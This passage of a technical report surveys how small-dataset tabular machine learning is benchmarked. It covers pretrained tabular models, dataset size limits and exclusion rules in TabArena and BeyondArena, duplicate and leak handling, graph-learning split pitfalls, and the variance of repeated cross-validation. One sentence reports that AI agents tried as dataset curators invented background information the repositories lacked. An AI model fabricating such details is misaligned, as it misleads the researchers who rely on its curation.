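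Across all 44 tables, TabPFN and AutoPrognosis ranked significantly better than logistic regression, while AutoGluon and HyperFast did not. But TabPFN's developers had used 45% of these tables when they designed its pretraining data, so its scores are probably too high. When Knauer and colleagues removed those tables, no difference between any two methods remained significant. Only about 24 tables were left, so the tests could have missed a real difference.

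They also looked for properties of a table that predict when the newer methods win. The automatic systems seemed to gain most on tables whose classes are hard to separate, while the pretrained networks seemed to gain most on tables with particular feature distributions, perhaps those resembling their pretraining data. They tested 3,932 properties on only 44 tables, so some strong correlations will have arisen by chance.

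The benchmark is less informative about boosted trees. Its tables have no missing values and their categories are already encoded as numbers, so it doesn't test two difficulties that boosted trees handle well. All the networks in it predate 2025.

### A ladder of training sizes

To find where deep models start to lose, Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, trained data generators on the same dataset at many sizes. A generator learns from a table and produces similar artificial rows, which a hospital might share when it can't share its records. The study didn't test classifiers, so its results apply to them only by analogy, based on both being networks trained from scratch on a few hundred rows.

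Shrivastava *preregistered* the study, publishing the hypothesis, the score and the conditions for rejecting the hypothesis before the main runs. Shrivastava drew training sets of 200 to 20,000 rows from eight public datasets and kept the test sets at full size. The study also used four clinical research datasets that were already small. It compared three deep generators (CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM) with four simple ones. The strongest simple ones were two versions of SMOTE, which creates new rows by interpolating between similar real ones. To score a generator, Shrivastava trained three ordinary classifiers on its artificial rows and averaged their AUCs on real test rows. Each tunable generator got about 20 tuning trials, and every generator ran with five seeds. All 2,220 runs finished.

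In 23 of the 24 pairings of a deep generator with a dataset, the deep generator did not beat the best simple generator by more than the variation between seeds at any training-set size. The simple generators' advantage was clearest on the larger training sets, the opposite of what Shrivastava had expected. The best simple generator beat all three deep generators on 62% of datasets at the three smallest sizes and on every dataset from 2,000 rows upwards.

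A second prediction failed as well. Shrivastava expected the ranking of the three deep generators to change between neighbouring sizes below 5,000 rows. The measure was *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Shrivastava had undertaken to reject the prediction if tau averaged 0.8 or more, and it came to 0.806. Between 200 and 500 rows it was 0.917. With three generators, one swap of neighbours gives a tau of 1/3, so this average over eight datasets means a single swap:

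$$\frac{7\times 1+\tfrac13}{8}\approx 0.917$$

That swap took place on a table of census records, where TabDDPM's AUC fell from 0.834 at 200 rows to 0.771 at 500, and its standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.013 to 0.119. One failed run could account for the change, since four runs at 0.83 and one at 0.535, close to guessing, would give almost exactly the 500-row figures. Shrivastava attributes the stable order to the three generators all doing poorly in the same way when data are scarce.

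The ranking of the three weak models is stable, but the top of the table is not reliable. In 43 of the 53 combinations of dataset and size (81%), the gap between the two best methods was smaller than their variation between seeds. In some of these cases, the two best methods were just the two versions of SMOTE. The variation is also that of single runs, and an average of five runs is more than twice as precise, so the 81% is mainly a warning about benchmark tables that rely on one run per model.

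Researchers often study small data by shrinking a large dataset, and the four clinical datasets served as a test of this shortcut. The rankings of the seven generators on these datasets agreed only moderately with the rankings on shrunken datasets of similar size, with an average tau of 0.57 to 0.64. At a tau of 0.57, four or five of the 21 pairs of generators are in the opposite order. Versions of SMOTE led almost everywhere on the shrunken datasets, but TabDDPM came first on a heart-disease table and TVAE on a heart-failure table.

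These wins were tiny, with TabDDPM scoring 0.922 against 0.921 and TVAE scoring 0.588 against 0.574, where both scores had a standard deviation of 0.034. The test sets for both tables had only about 60 patients, so evaluation noise must explain part of the disagreement. Shrivastava considers four datasets enough to raise the question but not to settle it.

The tuning may also have hurt CTGAN, a deep generator. At 200 rows, the search chose training batches of 500 or 1,000 rows on six of the eight datasets, so each batch contained the same rows several times.

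### What pretraining changed

Tabular foundation models don't fit their weights to the hospital's table at all. TabPFN v2, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, brought this approach to tables of up to 10,000 rows. Together with a rival called TabICL it displaced boosted trees at the top of the benchmarks, as Qu and colleagues recount. Their own model, TabICLv2, has about 28 million weights. Pretraining chooses the weights θ that minimise

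$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\sim p}\big[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}},\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})\big]$$

p is a program that produces random tables, and 𝒟 is one of those tables, divided into training and test rows. The network takes the training rows with their labels and a test row without its label as input, and q is the probability it assigns to the correct label. The average covers about 35 million artificial tables for TabICLv2 and about 130 million for TabPFN v2. Ordinary training would instead average over the hospital's 200 patients.

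The TabICLv2 program makes each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, passing random numbers through it, and taking the columns from different points in the network. The links between causes and effects are random functions of eight kinds, including straight lines, small neural networks and sets of decision trees. The program discards tables whose label a simple tree model can't predict better than a constant guess. When Qu and colleagues replaced the program with an older, less varied one, accuracy fell more than with any other single change they tried.

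This avoids all the difficulties above. The 28 million weights are fixed before the hospital's data arrive, so they can't memorise the 200 patients. The network learns what columns tend to be like from the artificial tables. Because it isn't trained on the new table, it needs no early stopping, and no run can fail to converge. In cross-validation, the validation patients can also serve as input for the final predictions.

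Qu and colleagues compared nine methods using only 16 training examples drawn from larger datasets. They ran every method with default settings and scored it on up to 1,984 test cases. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Method | Kind | Classification (101 datasets) | Regression (119 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | pretrained | 4.00 | 4.18 |
| TabICLv2 | pretrained | 4.11 | 5.02 |
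| ExtraTrees | forest | 4.49 | 5.52 |
| Random forest | forest | 4.91 | 6.22 |
| RealMLP | MLP | 6.00 | 5.21 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 6.07 | 7.89 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 6.57 | 7.45 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 6.76 | 8.61 |
| TabM | MLP | 6.96 | 7.13 |

TabICLv2 was pretrained only on datasets with at least 300 training rows. But its lead over the forests in classification is modest, and the test left out logistic regression, a natural competitor when there are 16 examples. All the datasets were also made by shrinking larger ones, so Shrivastava's doubt about that shortcut applies here too.

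In a smaller test on nine classification datasets, Qu and colleagues gave general language models the tables as text. With eight examples, Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded by newer models, was right 53.6% of the time and TabICLv2 51.5%. TabICLv2 led 58.6% to 54.1% with 16 examples and 65.9% to 60.6% with 64.

### Results by table size in 2026

*Beyond IID* (2026) provides the most detailed comparison across dataset sizes. Its benchmark, BeyondArena, includes 11 models and 142 datasets, which it groups by number of training rows. The "tiny" group covers most of what this report counts as small datasets.

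| Training rows | Class | Pretrained models against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | tiny | ahead |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | small | ahead |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | medium | competitive |
| over 100,000 | large | behind tuned trees and networks |

Across all dataset sizes, pretrained models were significantly better than every other type of model on half the datasets, and at least one of them tied with the best alternative on a further 20%. The pretrained models ran without tuning, while the others had 25 random configurations each and got their best results by combining several of them. This small tuning budget is an acknowledged limitation, and a larger one might narrow the gap.

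Pretrained models also trailed traditional ones on grouped data, where the model has to predict for groups it has never seen, as when records from five hospitals are used to predict outcomes at a sixth. When the researchers analysed all the properties of a dataset together, only grouped data and having more than 100,000 training rows predicted poor performance by the pretrained models. These models are therefore strongest on a small table from one hospital, used for that hospital's own patients, and the case for them is weaker when the predictions are for another hospital's patients.

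Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest pretrained models won about 83% of the 189 classification tasks in the TabBench V2 benchmark, but that boosted trees remained the better choice for fairly small tables in which many columns hold categories such as blood type. The benchmark didn't include logistic regression.

The TabArena leaderboard shows the same pattern, and TabArena has since expanded it to include grouped and time-ordered data. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the leaderboard from 10 June 2026, with pretrained models at the top. Models are ranked by Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise wins and losses. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points. A tuned random forest scored 1,171, boosted trees scored about 260 points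 higher than the tuned forest, and tuned linear models scored 962. The ratings cover 51 datasets, 36 of which are classed as small, but that category extends well beyond 1,000 rows.

The ranking of the top models changes within months. In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* rated 13 models on 19 datasets of 435 to 48,800 rows. The pretrained LimiX-2 came first with 1,503 points, while TabICLv2, a leader earlier in the year, had 1,022. All nine pretrained models rated above LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees, which had 673. Logistic regression had 554 points and XGBoost had 527, whereas on TabArena tuned boosted trees were far ahead of linear models. With only 19 datasets, a few unusual results can change a rating substantially, and points on this benchmark are not comparable with points on TabArena.

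Many of the people who run these benchmarks also build the models. *Beyond IID* discloses that two of its researchers worked on TabPFN-2.6, two others worked on TabICLv2, and four are affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models. Four of its researchers maintain TabArena. NeuralkAI made TabBench, and the Seldon models rest on the same suite. These ties don't make the results wrong. *Beyond IID* publishes its code and data and reports where the pretrained models lose, and Kalelioğlu's ratings also put those models ahead.

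Still, a developer can unintentionally favour a model by designing it with the test datasets in mind, as happened with TabPFN and the 44 tables of Knauer and colleagues. Pretraining on artificial tables keeps a benchmark's rows out of the model, but design choices can leak information from the benchmark. Qu and colleagues guarded against this on one of their two main benchmarks by excluding the datasets they had used during development. They also suspect that TabDPT's pretraining data, which comes from real tables, may have included some of TabArena's datasets with numerical targets.

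## Choosing datasets and setting a minimum size

Developers who design a model with the test datasets in mind are one way for a benchmark to mislead. Another is the choice of datasets itself, and running more seeds or more splits doesn't correct it. A claim that deep models beat boosted trees on small medical tables concerns a population of tasks, and most of those tables never leave the hospital that made them. The benchmark's datasets stand in for that population. If T is one task and P the population, the quantity of interest is

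$$\Delta(P)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim P}\big[R_T(F_{\text{deep}})-R_T(F_{\text{base}})\big]$$

where R_T is an algorithm's expected error on task T at that task's training size. An *exclusion criterion*, a stated rule that keeps a dataset out of the benchmark, replaces P with the tasks that pass the rule. If the rule removes every table under 3,000 rows, the benchmark may estimate Δ very precisely for tasks the hospital doesn't have. If the rule depends on the scores of the models under comparison, it also changes Δ directly, because it selects on part of the result.

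Benchmark organisers first have to decide which tasks the claim is about. They then set a minimum and maximum dataset size and decide how to handle duplicates, features that reveal the answer, rows that depend on one another, and tasks that are too easy or that nobody would solve in practice.

### Three sets of rules

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) used explicit criteria to choose 45 datasets. Tree-based models beat the neural networks of the time on training sets of about 10,000 rows. That result predates the pretrained models that now lead on small tables, but the criteria are still an example of careful filtering.

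*TabArena* started from 1,053 differently named datasets that 13 earlier benchmark studies had used, and kept 51. Two of the researchers went through the list by hand. For BeyondArena, the benchmark in *Beyond IID*, four curators considered 1,128 datasets and kept 142. They also tried AI agents, but the agents invented background information that the data repositories lacked.

| Decision | Grinsztajn and colleagues | TabArena | BeyondArena |
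|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dataset | 3,000 rows | 500 training rows | 100 training rows |
| Largest dataset | training set cut to 10,000 | 250,000 training rows | cut to 1 million training rows |
| Too easy | simple models within 5% of complex ones | one model always perfect, or an exact tie for first place | all untuned models tie |
| Rows ordered in time or grouped | out | out | in, with splits to match |
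| Datasets kept | 45 | 51 of 1,053 | 142 of 1,128 |

The hospital's table, with 200 training patients, would qualify only for BeyondArena.

TabArena's researchers give some counts of what they removed:

| Reason | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Alternative version of another dataset | 254 |
| Too small (counting only those with a known publication date) | 142 |
| Needs a split by time or by group | 68 |
| Images of handwritten digits or letters | at least 16 |
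| Too large, with no other fault | 0 |
| Too easy, among those that passed the other rules | 0 |

The curators stopped at the first clear reason for excluding a dataset, so one that was both too small and a duplicate is counted under only one of those faults, and the table understates how common each fault is. Even so, the minimum size removed nearly three times as many datasets as the benchmark kept. Of the 119 datasets that passed every other rule, 68 were excluded because a random split didn't suit the task. BeyondArena's curators report that most of the datasets they considered were duplicates, didn't represent a real application, or didn't come from a prediction task.

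Few datasets from older benchmarks meet TabArena's selection rules. By its researchers' count, 12 of the 47 datasets in the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues qualify, along with 9 of the 72 in OpenML-CC18 and 13 of the 196 in the benchmark of McElfresh and colleagues. None of the eight in TabReD qualify, but TabReD is a collection of time-ordered tasks, which TabArena left out on purpose. A low pass rate can therefore reflect a difference in scope as well as poor data.

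### The case for a minimum, and what it removes

TabArena argues that tiny datasets need methods that focus on avoiding overfitting, while large ones need methods that train quickly, so each should have its own evaluation procedure. Setting a minimum size also reduces noise in the results. With cross-validation, the standard error of an 80% accuracy is about 3.2 points on a table of 155 rows, the smallest in BeyondArena, and 1.5 points on one of 748 rows, the smallest in TabArena.

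But a minimum size excludes more tables from some fields than from others. *Beyond IID* lists 142 tables, of which 37 have fewer than 748 rows, and 27 of those 37 are medical. TabArena's minimum would remove about a quarter of the benchmark, mostly medical tables like the hospital's.

Researchers still publish tiny datasets, although *TabArena* describes them as probably a relic of a time when people collected less data. Only four of its 142 dated examples appeared after 2010, and many seem to come from textbooks and tutorials. In BeyondArena, however, 12 of the 37 smallest tables are from after 2010, including a 2023 table on gallstone disease in 319 patients and a 2025 table on 597 drugs that may trigger autoimmune disease. BeyondArena's curators searched for new datasets, so these figures can't show what share of recent tables is tiny.

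The TabArena team had listed tiny data as future work, and several of its members went on to build BeyondArena.

### How size limits can pick the winner

A size limit can also decide which model wins. Take two invented models whose error rates depend on the number of training rows n:

$$R_A(n)=0.20+\frac{4}{n},\qquad R_B(n)=0.16+\frac{20}{n}$$

The first term is the error that remains with unlimited data (the model's *bias*, plus whatever no model could predict). The second is the extra error from learning on a limited sample, caused by the model's *variance*. Model A is less flexible and has lower variance, while model B is more flexible and needs more data. They perform equally well at 400 rows. B will therefore do better on every dataset in a benchmark that includes only tables with at least 500 training rows, and A will do better on every dataset in one where no table has more than 300.

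Something like this may have happened in time-series classification, where the task is to label a recording such as a heartbeat or a whale call. The field's standard test is the UCR archive. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) reports that it grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128, and that at least a thousand papers had used it. But the datasets are small. *MONSTER* (Dempster, Foumani and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of 217 training examples for the UCR datasets and 255 for the UEA archive, its counterpart for recordings with several channels.

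Dempster and colleagues argue that these archives have favoured methods with low variance. Nearly all the leading methods average many models, penalise large weights, or feed very many features into a simple linear model. Large neural networks have had less influence here than in image recognition, although one, InceptionTime, is among the most accurate methods on the archives.

Dempster and colleagues trained two networks on increasing amounts of satellite data to identify what grows on each patch of land. One had a single layer of random filters, and the other was an ordinary two-layer network. The network with random filters made fewer errors when training data were scarce, but more when they were plentiful. This result comes from one dataset, and they caution that the way error changes with training size also depends on how well each model suits the task.

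Dempster and colleagues offer MONSTER, a collection of 29 datasets with between 10,299 and about 59 million recordings each, as a complement to the older archives. Results on MONSTER alone would be of little use to a clinic with 217 recordings, because the datasets are so much larger. Researchers have begun to use MONSTER alongside the older archives. *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026), for example, reports results on all 29 MONSTER datasets and on the 30 in the UEA archive.

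For tables in 2026, the maximum size seems to matter more than the minimum, at least for pretrained models. *Beyond IID* gives every method a normalised error on each dataset, from 0 for the best of 27 entries to 1 for the worst. The averages for the pretrained models are:

| Training rows | Datasets | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 52 | 0.183 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | 0.135 |
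| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | 0.212 |
| over 100,000 | 22 | 0.528 |

The first three averages don't differ significantly from one another, while the last differs from all three. Weighted by the number of datasets, the average over the whole benchmark is 0.23. Limiting the benchmark to datasets with at most 100,000 rows would lower it to 0.175 without any change to the models. Two of the three pretrained models in the main comparison didn't run on the largest datasets and were assigned a default random forest's scores there. But in a separate comparison, two pretrained models that did run on them also fell far behind.

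The choice of datasets can affect results even when the size limits are the same. BeyondArena compared 49 datasets retained from TabArena with 20 new ones that also fit TabArena's rules. Pretrained models dominated on the old datasets, but RealMLP, an ordinary network with carefully chosen settings, overtook them on the new ones. BeyondArena attributes this to several of the new datasets being near TabArena's upper size limit, having many columns, or having categorical columns with many different values. The TabArena datasets had also been public for some time, so the developers of pretrained models may have made design choices that suit them. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and 20 datasets is a small sample.

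### Reporting by size class

One answer to the dispute over size limits is to include datasets of many sizes and report results for each size class separately, as BeyondArena does. Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, point out that one algorithm may be better on small datasets and another on large ones, so two studies that each find one of these results don't contradict each other. A researcher who states in advance that the claim concerns small tables has a good reason to test only those.

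Each class needs enough datasets, however. Kohli and colleagues collected 187 classification datasets from recent papers on deep learning for tables and ran 11 models on them. Rankings on small random subsets varied so much that they could support contradictory conclusions. When the researchers sorted the datasets by age and ranked the models on ten consecutive datasets at a time, the top model kept changing. FT-Transformer, a deep model, came first on datasets from around 2014, while four tree-based methods each led at some point on datasets from 1998 to 2012. These models are now dated, but ten datasets are too few to rank newer ones reliably too.

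Dataset size is also correlated with other properties. In BeyondArena, 57% of the time-ordered datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. A model that does poorly on large datasets will therefore also look poor on time-ordered ones, even if the time order itself doesn't affect its performance.

### Cutting large datasets down

Another way to control size is to use only some of the rows in large datasets. In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) test models that predict a whole range of possible outcomes for a numerical target. They use at most 3,000 rows from each of 101 datasets, which gives up to 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows per fold in five-fold cross-validation. This limits computation without excluding datasets for being too large. They report that the order of the leading models holds across dataset sizes.

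The cap also keeps every comparison well below 100,000 rows, the range where pretrained models do best in BeyondArena. As expected, pretrained models lead ScoringBench, significantly ahead of baselines built on XGBoost, but this result doesn't show how they compare on larger tables. A table cut to 2,400 rows also may not behave like one that was always that small, as Shrivastava's clinical datasets suggested.

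A study of how well a model learns from 2,400 examples needs a cap on training rows but not on test rows. Capping the test rows only adds evaluation noise, which a researcher can reduce by leaving the test set large, as Shrivastava did.

### Tasks that are too easy

Some datasets can't separate good models from mediocre ones. Every model may get every case right, or the outcomes may be so random that no model does much better than guessing. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed a dataset if the better of two simple models, a single decision tree and a linear or logistic regression, came within 5% of the scores of both an untuned ResNet and an untuned boosted-tree model. For example, if both complex models scored 0.80, a simple model scoring above 0.76 would disqualify the dataset.

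Grinsztajn and colleagues argue that tree ensembles usually beat single trees and logistic regression, so a near-tie between a simple model and an ensemble suggests that the simple model is already close to the best achievable score. Other benchmarks drop only datasets that a very simple classifier separates perfectly. Grinsztajn and colleagues object that this ignores how much the best achievable score varies between tasks. If no model could exceed 82% on a task and logistic regression reaches 81%, other models can improve on it by at most one percentage point.

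This reasoning holds for comparing boosted trees with deep networks, but in a comparison with a simple baseline, the filter removes the datasets where the methods tie, and those ties are part of the answer. Logistic regression came within 3% of the best newer method on 55% of the 44 small tables that Knauer and colleagues tested. A rule like the 5% rule would have removed more than half of that benchmark, and newer methods would have looked much better on the remaining tables. This comparison is rough, because Knauer and colleagues measured AUC and used different models.

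The filter can also favour the models it uses. It drops any dataset on which neither the ResNet nor the boosted trees clearly beat the simple models, even if a third kind of model would have done well. The filter is also noisy on small datasets. In the earlier example with 60 test patients, the gap between two models had a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a 4-point threshold would keep some datasets only because a complex model scored well by chance. If the researcher then reports scores from the same test patients, the published result includes that chance advantage. This is less of a problem with 3,000 rows or more.

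Grinsztajn and colleagues also removed missing values and dropped categorical columns with more than 20 different values, which probably worked against the tree-based models that won their comparison. In BeyondArena, boosted trees do better relative to pretrained models on datasets with missing values or many-valued categorical columns, although the link with many-valued columns disappears after accounting for dataset size. If the same was true of the neural networks of 2022, the trees would have won by more on the unfiltered data, so these steps don't undermine the conclusion that trees did better.

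Later rules for excluding easy tasks are milder, but they still depend on model results. *TabArena* calls a dataset trivial if at least one model is consistently perfect on it, or if several models tie exactly for the best score. The first condition could hide a real advantage by excluding a dataset that only one model solves, though in practice it removed nothing. BeyondArena calls a dataset trivial only if all untuned models get the same better-than-random score, so its rule can't favour any of them. It dropped one dataset that TabArena had kept, *anneal*, because every model classified it perfectly.

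The safest course is to set the rules before running the models, as Shrivastava did by preregistering. If a rule depends on scores, the researcher can get them from models outside the comparison or from rows that the final test won't use, then publish the ranking with and without the rule. Many decisions still require judgement, so TabArena and BeyondArena both publish notes on individual datasets for others to dispute. Kohli and colleagues avoided some of these judgements by taking their list of papers from someone else's survey, and they left out two methods that some of them had helped develop.

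### Duplicates, leaks and dependent rows

Including several versions of a dataset gives the same task extra weight. TabArena removed 254 alternative versions. Most came from PMLB, which contributed 118 physics equations and 62 variations on artificial formulas. If kept, those 180 would have made up 17% of the 1,053 datasets.

Landsgesell and colleagues, who also draw on PMLB, filter duplicates by name, but this doesn't catch such families because each equation has its own name. BeyondArena's curators could identify duplicates only by tracing each dataset to its original source, because people upload the same data to Kaggle and OpenML under new names. They suspect that Kaggle's system of votes and medals encourages this. Different benchmarks have also used one name for versions with different columns or even different targets, so comparing two papers' scores on a dataset of the same name can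 be meaningless.

Deciding what counts as a duplicate also takes judgement. BeyondArena includes three heart-disease tables, with 200 patients from Long Beach, 294 from Hungary and 303 from Cleveland. All three have the same 13 features and come from the same 1989 study. TabArena's rule against several datasets for one task from one source would probably exclude two of them. Keeping all three is defensible because patients differ between hospitals, but the same task then counts three times among BeyondArena's 52 tiny datasets.

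A *leak* is information about the answer that a model wouldn't have in real use. It can enter when someone transforms all the rows together before publishing the dataset, for instance by compressing many columns into a few combinations calculated from both training and test rows. If only the transformed version survives, nobody can undo the leak, so both benchmarks exclude the dataset.

Rows can also depend on one another, as when one patient contributes several recordings. Whether this rules out a random split depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same bank records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, and a random split matches that task well. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so they need to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones.

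TabArena excluded tasks of the second kind, while BeyondArena kept them and matched the splits to how the models would be used. Using the wrong split can change the ranking substantially. On two grouped datasets, Kendall's tau between the rankings from random and proper splits was only 0.49 and 0.60, so about a quarter and a fifth of the pairs of models, respectively, were in the opposite order.

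### Whether anyone would solve the task this way

Some datasets in tabular benchmarks are images stored as tables, with one column per pixel. Kohli and colleagues found two of these, MNIST and CIFAR-10, among the 187 datasets in their review. A network that works on the images directly does far better than any tabular method, so how tabular models rank on these datasets is of little practical interest. Curators disagree about whether to include simulated data. Grinsztajn and colleagues kept some simulations of practical importance, such as a physics dataset on the Higgs boson, while TabArena's researchers excluded them for consistency. BeyondArena's curators accept that such simulations represent real applications but leave them to specialised benchmarks.

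The origin of a dataset can be just as contentious. Kohli and colleagues couldn't establish whether a dataset on customers leaving a travel company was real or synthetic, and they list German Credit among the datasets that researchers should no longer use. BeyondArena and TabArena both include German Credit, and BeyondArena also includes a travel-company dataset of the same description. But BeyondArena's curators dropped TabArena's diabetes dataset because of ethical objections to using the patients' data.

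In machine learning on graphs, there are also doubts about how researchers construct the data. A graph is a set of points with links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that poor benchmarks are holding the field back. Some of the faults also occur in small tables. The popular MUTAG dataset has only 188 graphs, so scores on it vary widely. Other datasets have wrong labels or too few examples of some classes, and different papers split the same dataset differently.

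The paper also questions whether the links in graph datasets carry useful information. In some traffic datasets, researchers link two road sensors if a measure of their closeness passes a threshold, which they often choose by rule of thumb. In datasets of scientific articles, the links are citations, but an article's text may predict its subject better than its citations do. A graph network can score well on such data even if the graph didn't help. The paper argues from examples and doesn't count how many benchmarks have each fault.

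Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend that every benchmark include properly tuned baselines that ignore the links, and that researchers report each new method's gain over them. Unlike the 5% rule of Grinsztajn and colleagues, this approach keeps a dataset in the benchmark even when the simple model does just as well, and lets readers see that it did.

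## Splitting the data repeatedly to score each model

A researcher has to divide each dataset into training and test cases. For years, many researchers in machine learning on graphs reused a single division published in 2016, so a model could rank first partly because that division happened to suit it.

### One split for everybody

A graph neural network combines the features of each point in a graph with those of the points linked to it. In three standard citation datasets, CORA, CiteSeer and PubMed, the task is to predict each scientific article's subject. The 2016 split has 20 labelled articles per subject for training, 500 articles for validation and 1,000 for testing. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) trained four graph models on this split and on another random split of the same sizes. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

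| Dataset | Split | GCN | GAT | MoNet | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | published | 81.9 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 77.4 |
| CORA | another | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 74.5 |
| CiteSeer | published | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| CiteSeer | another | 68.6 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| PubMed | published | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| PubMed | another | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

With the published split, GAT, which learns how much weight to give each linked article, scored highest on CORA and CiteSeer, and the simpler GCN scored highest on PubMed. With the other split, GCN scored highest on CORA and CiteSeer, and MoNet scored highest on PubMed.

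Every model also lost between 6 and 10 points on PubMed. The standard error of a 75% accuracy on 1,000 test articles is about 1.4 points, so the test set alone can't explain the drop. PubMed has three subjects and therefore only 60 training articles, and the choice of those 60 probably accounts for most of it.

Shchur and colleagues then used 100 random splits of each of eight datasets, with 20 sets of starting weights per split and the same training procedure for every model. The leading models scored nearly the same. On CORA, GAT averaged 81.8%, GCN 81.5% and MoNet 81.3%, and the standard deviation across runs was 1.3 points for each. But every graph model still beat an MLP, which ignores the citations, by at least 18 points on CORA, a gap that would show on almost any split.

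GCN had the best average over all eight datasets, but part of its lead over GAT came from runs in which GAT failed. On a dataset of Amazon products, GAT scored below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs. Its mean was 85.7%, compared with 91.2% for GCN, although the medians were very close.

Practice has changed only partly since then. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) still used the public splits for its citation datasets, though it drew random splits for the others. *GraphBench* (2025) describes the field's evaluation protocols as inconsistent. *GraphNetz* (2026) argues that if the leading software ran every model with many seeds by default, every paper would report multi-seed results without extra effort. GraphNetz is a tool of this kind, so its developers stand to benefit from the argument.

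The same habit appears outside graph learning. *TabArena* lists 13 earlier benchmark studies of tabular models. Five of them scored every model on a single outer split, three more did so on some of their datasets, and the other five used between 3 and 10 splits. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of systematic reviews covering 10,963 healthcare studies that used machine learning. The reviews report cross-validation in fewer than 14% of these studies.

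### Which sources of variation matter most

A researcher who can do only a few runs has to decide what to change between them, such as the split, the starting weights, the order of the training examples or the hyperparameter search. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares these on five tasks, four with large image or language networks and one with a small MLP that predicts whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule.

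The researchers changed one source of variation at a time, 200 times each, and held everything else fixed. To vary the data, they used the *bootstrap*. From a dataset of n examples, they drew n at random, allowing repeats, and trained on those. They tested on the examples they hadn't drawn, about 37% of the total.

The choice of data was the largest source of variation. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples or, on average, rerunning the hyperparameter search with the data and seeds held fixed. On the classification tasks, the binomial formula predicted the variation from the data well, so most of that variation was evaluation noise.

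A common practice in deep learning is to train a model several times on one split and average the scores. The researchers compared such averages with an ideal procedure that draws a new split and repeats the hyperparameter search for every run. Averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was, at best, as precise as averaging two ideal runs. When the runs differed only in their data splits, the average was as precise as that of 2 to 10 ideal runs. When everything varied except the hyperparameter search, it was as precise as that of 2 to 100, depending on the task.

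That last procedure took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 ideal runs. It takes no more time than changing the starting weights alone, and its average is more precise because the runs have less in common. When runs share a test set, averaging them can't remove the error that comes from that set being unusually easy or hard.

### Three ways to split again

Suppose the hospital tests on 60 of its 300 patients at a time. Five-fold cross-validation takes five fits and tests every patient once. *Repeated five-fold cross-validation* shuffles the patients and starts again, so four repeats take 20 fits and test every patient four times. With *repeated random splits*, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, each split draws 60 test patients at random, independently of the earlier splits.

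Researchers can stop random splitting after any number of fits, but some patients will be tested more often than others. If each split holds out 20% of the patients, the chance that five splits all miss a given patient is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about 98 of the 300 patients would go untested. After 20 splits, only three or four would.

Eve and colleagues compared the two methods on medical images, using study sets of 300. After the first five fits, five-fold cross-validation was clearly more precise for one of the three networks. After 20 fits, the two methods were about equally precise for all three.

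### What the variance formula predicts

Let σ² be the variance of the score from one split, and τ the covariance between the scores from two different splits. The average of K random splits then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_K)=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau\;\approx\;\sigma^2\left(t+\frac{1-t}{K}\right)$$

where t is the share of the data in each test set. The equality is exact. The approximation, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, sets τ equal to tσ². Two random test sets of 60 patients from the same 300 have 12 patients in common on average, or 20% of each set. If the two trained predictors make the same mistakes, those 12 patients contribute the same errors to both scores, and the scores have a correlation of about 0.2.

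For t = 0.2, the term in brackets is 0.2 + 0.8/K. The table applies it to a model whose true accuracy is 80% and whose score on 60 patients has a standard error of 5.2 points.

| Random splits | Share of single-split variance | Standard error | Equivalent single test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.2 points | 60 patients |
| 5 | 0.36 | 3.1 points | 167 patients |
| 20 | 0.24 | 2.5 points | 250 patients |
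| no limit | 0.20 | 2.3 points | 300 patients |

Five splits remove almost two thirds of the variance, and the next 15 remove only another 12% of the original amount. Under the same assumption, one pass of five-fold cross-validation would match the last row, because it tests all 300 patients. This is the reason for the usual advice to stop once every example has been in a test set.

### How much precision repeated splits add

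Eve and colleagues tested that advice. They measured the *sample gain*, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of K splits. In the table above, the predicted gain is 60/60 = 1 for one split, 167/60 = 2.8 for five and 250/60 = 4.2 for 20, and it cannot exceed 5.

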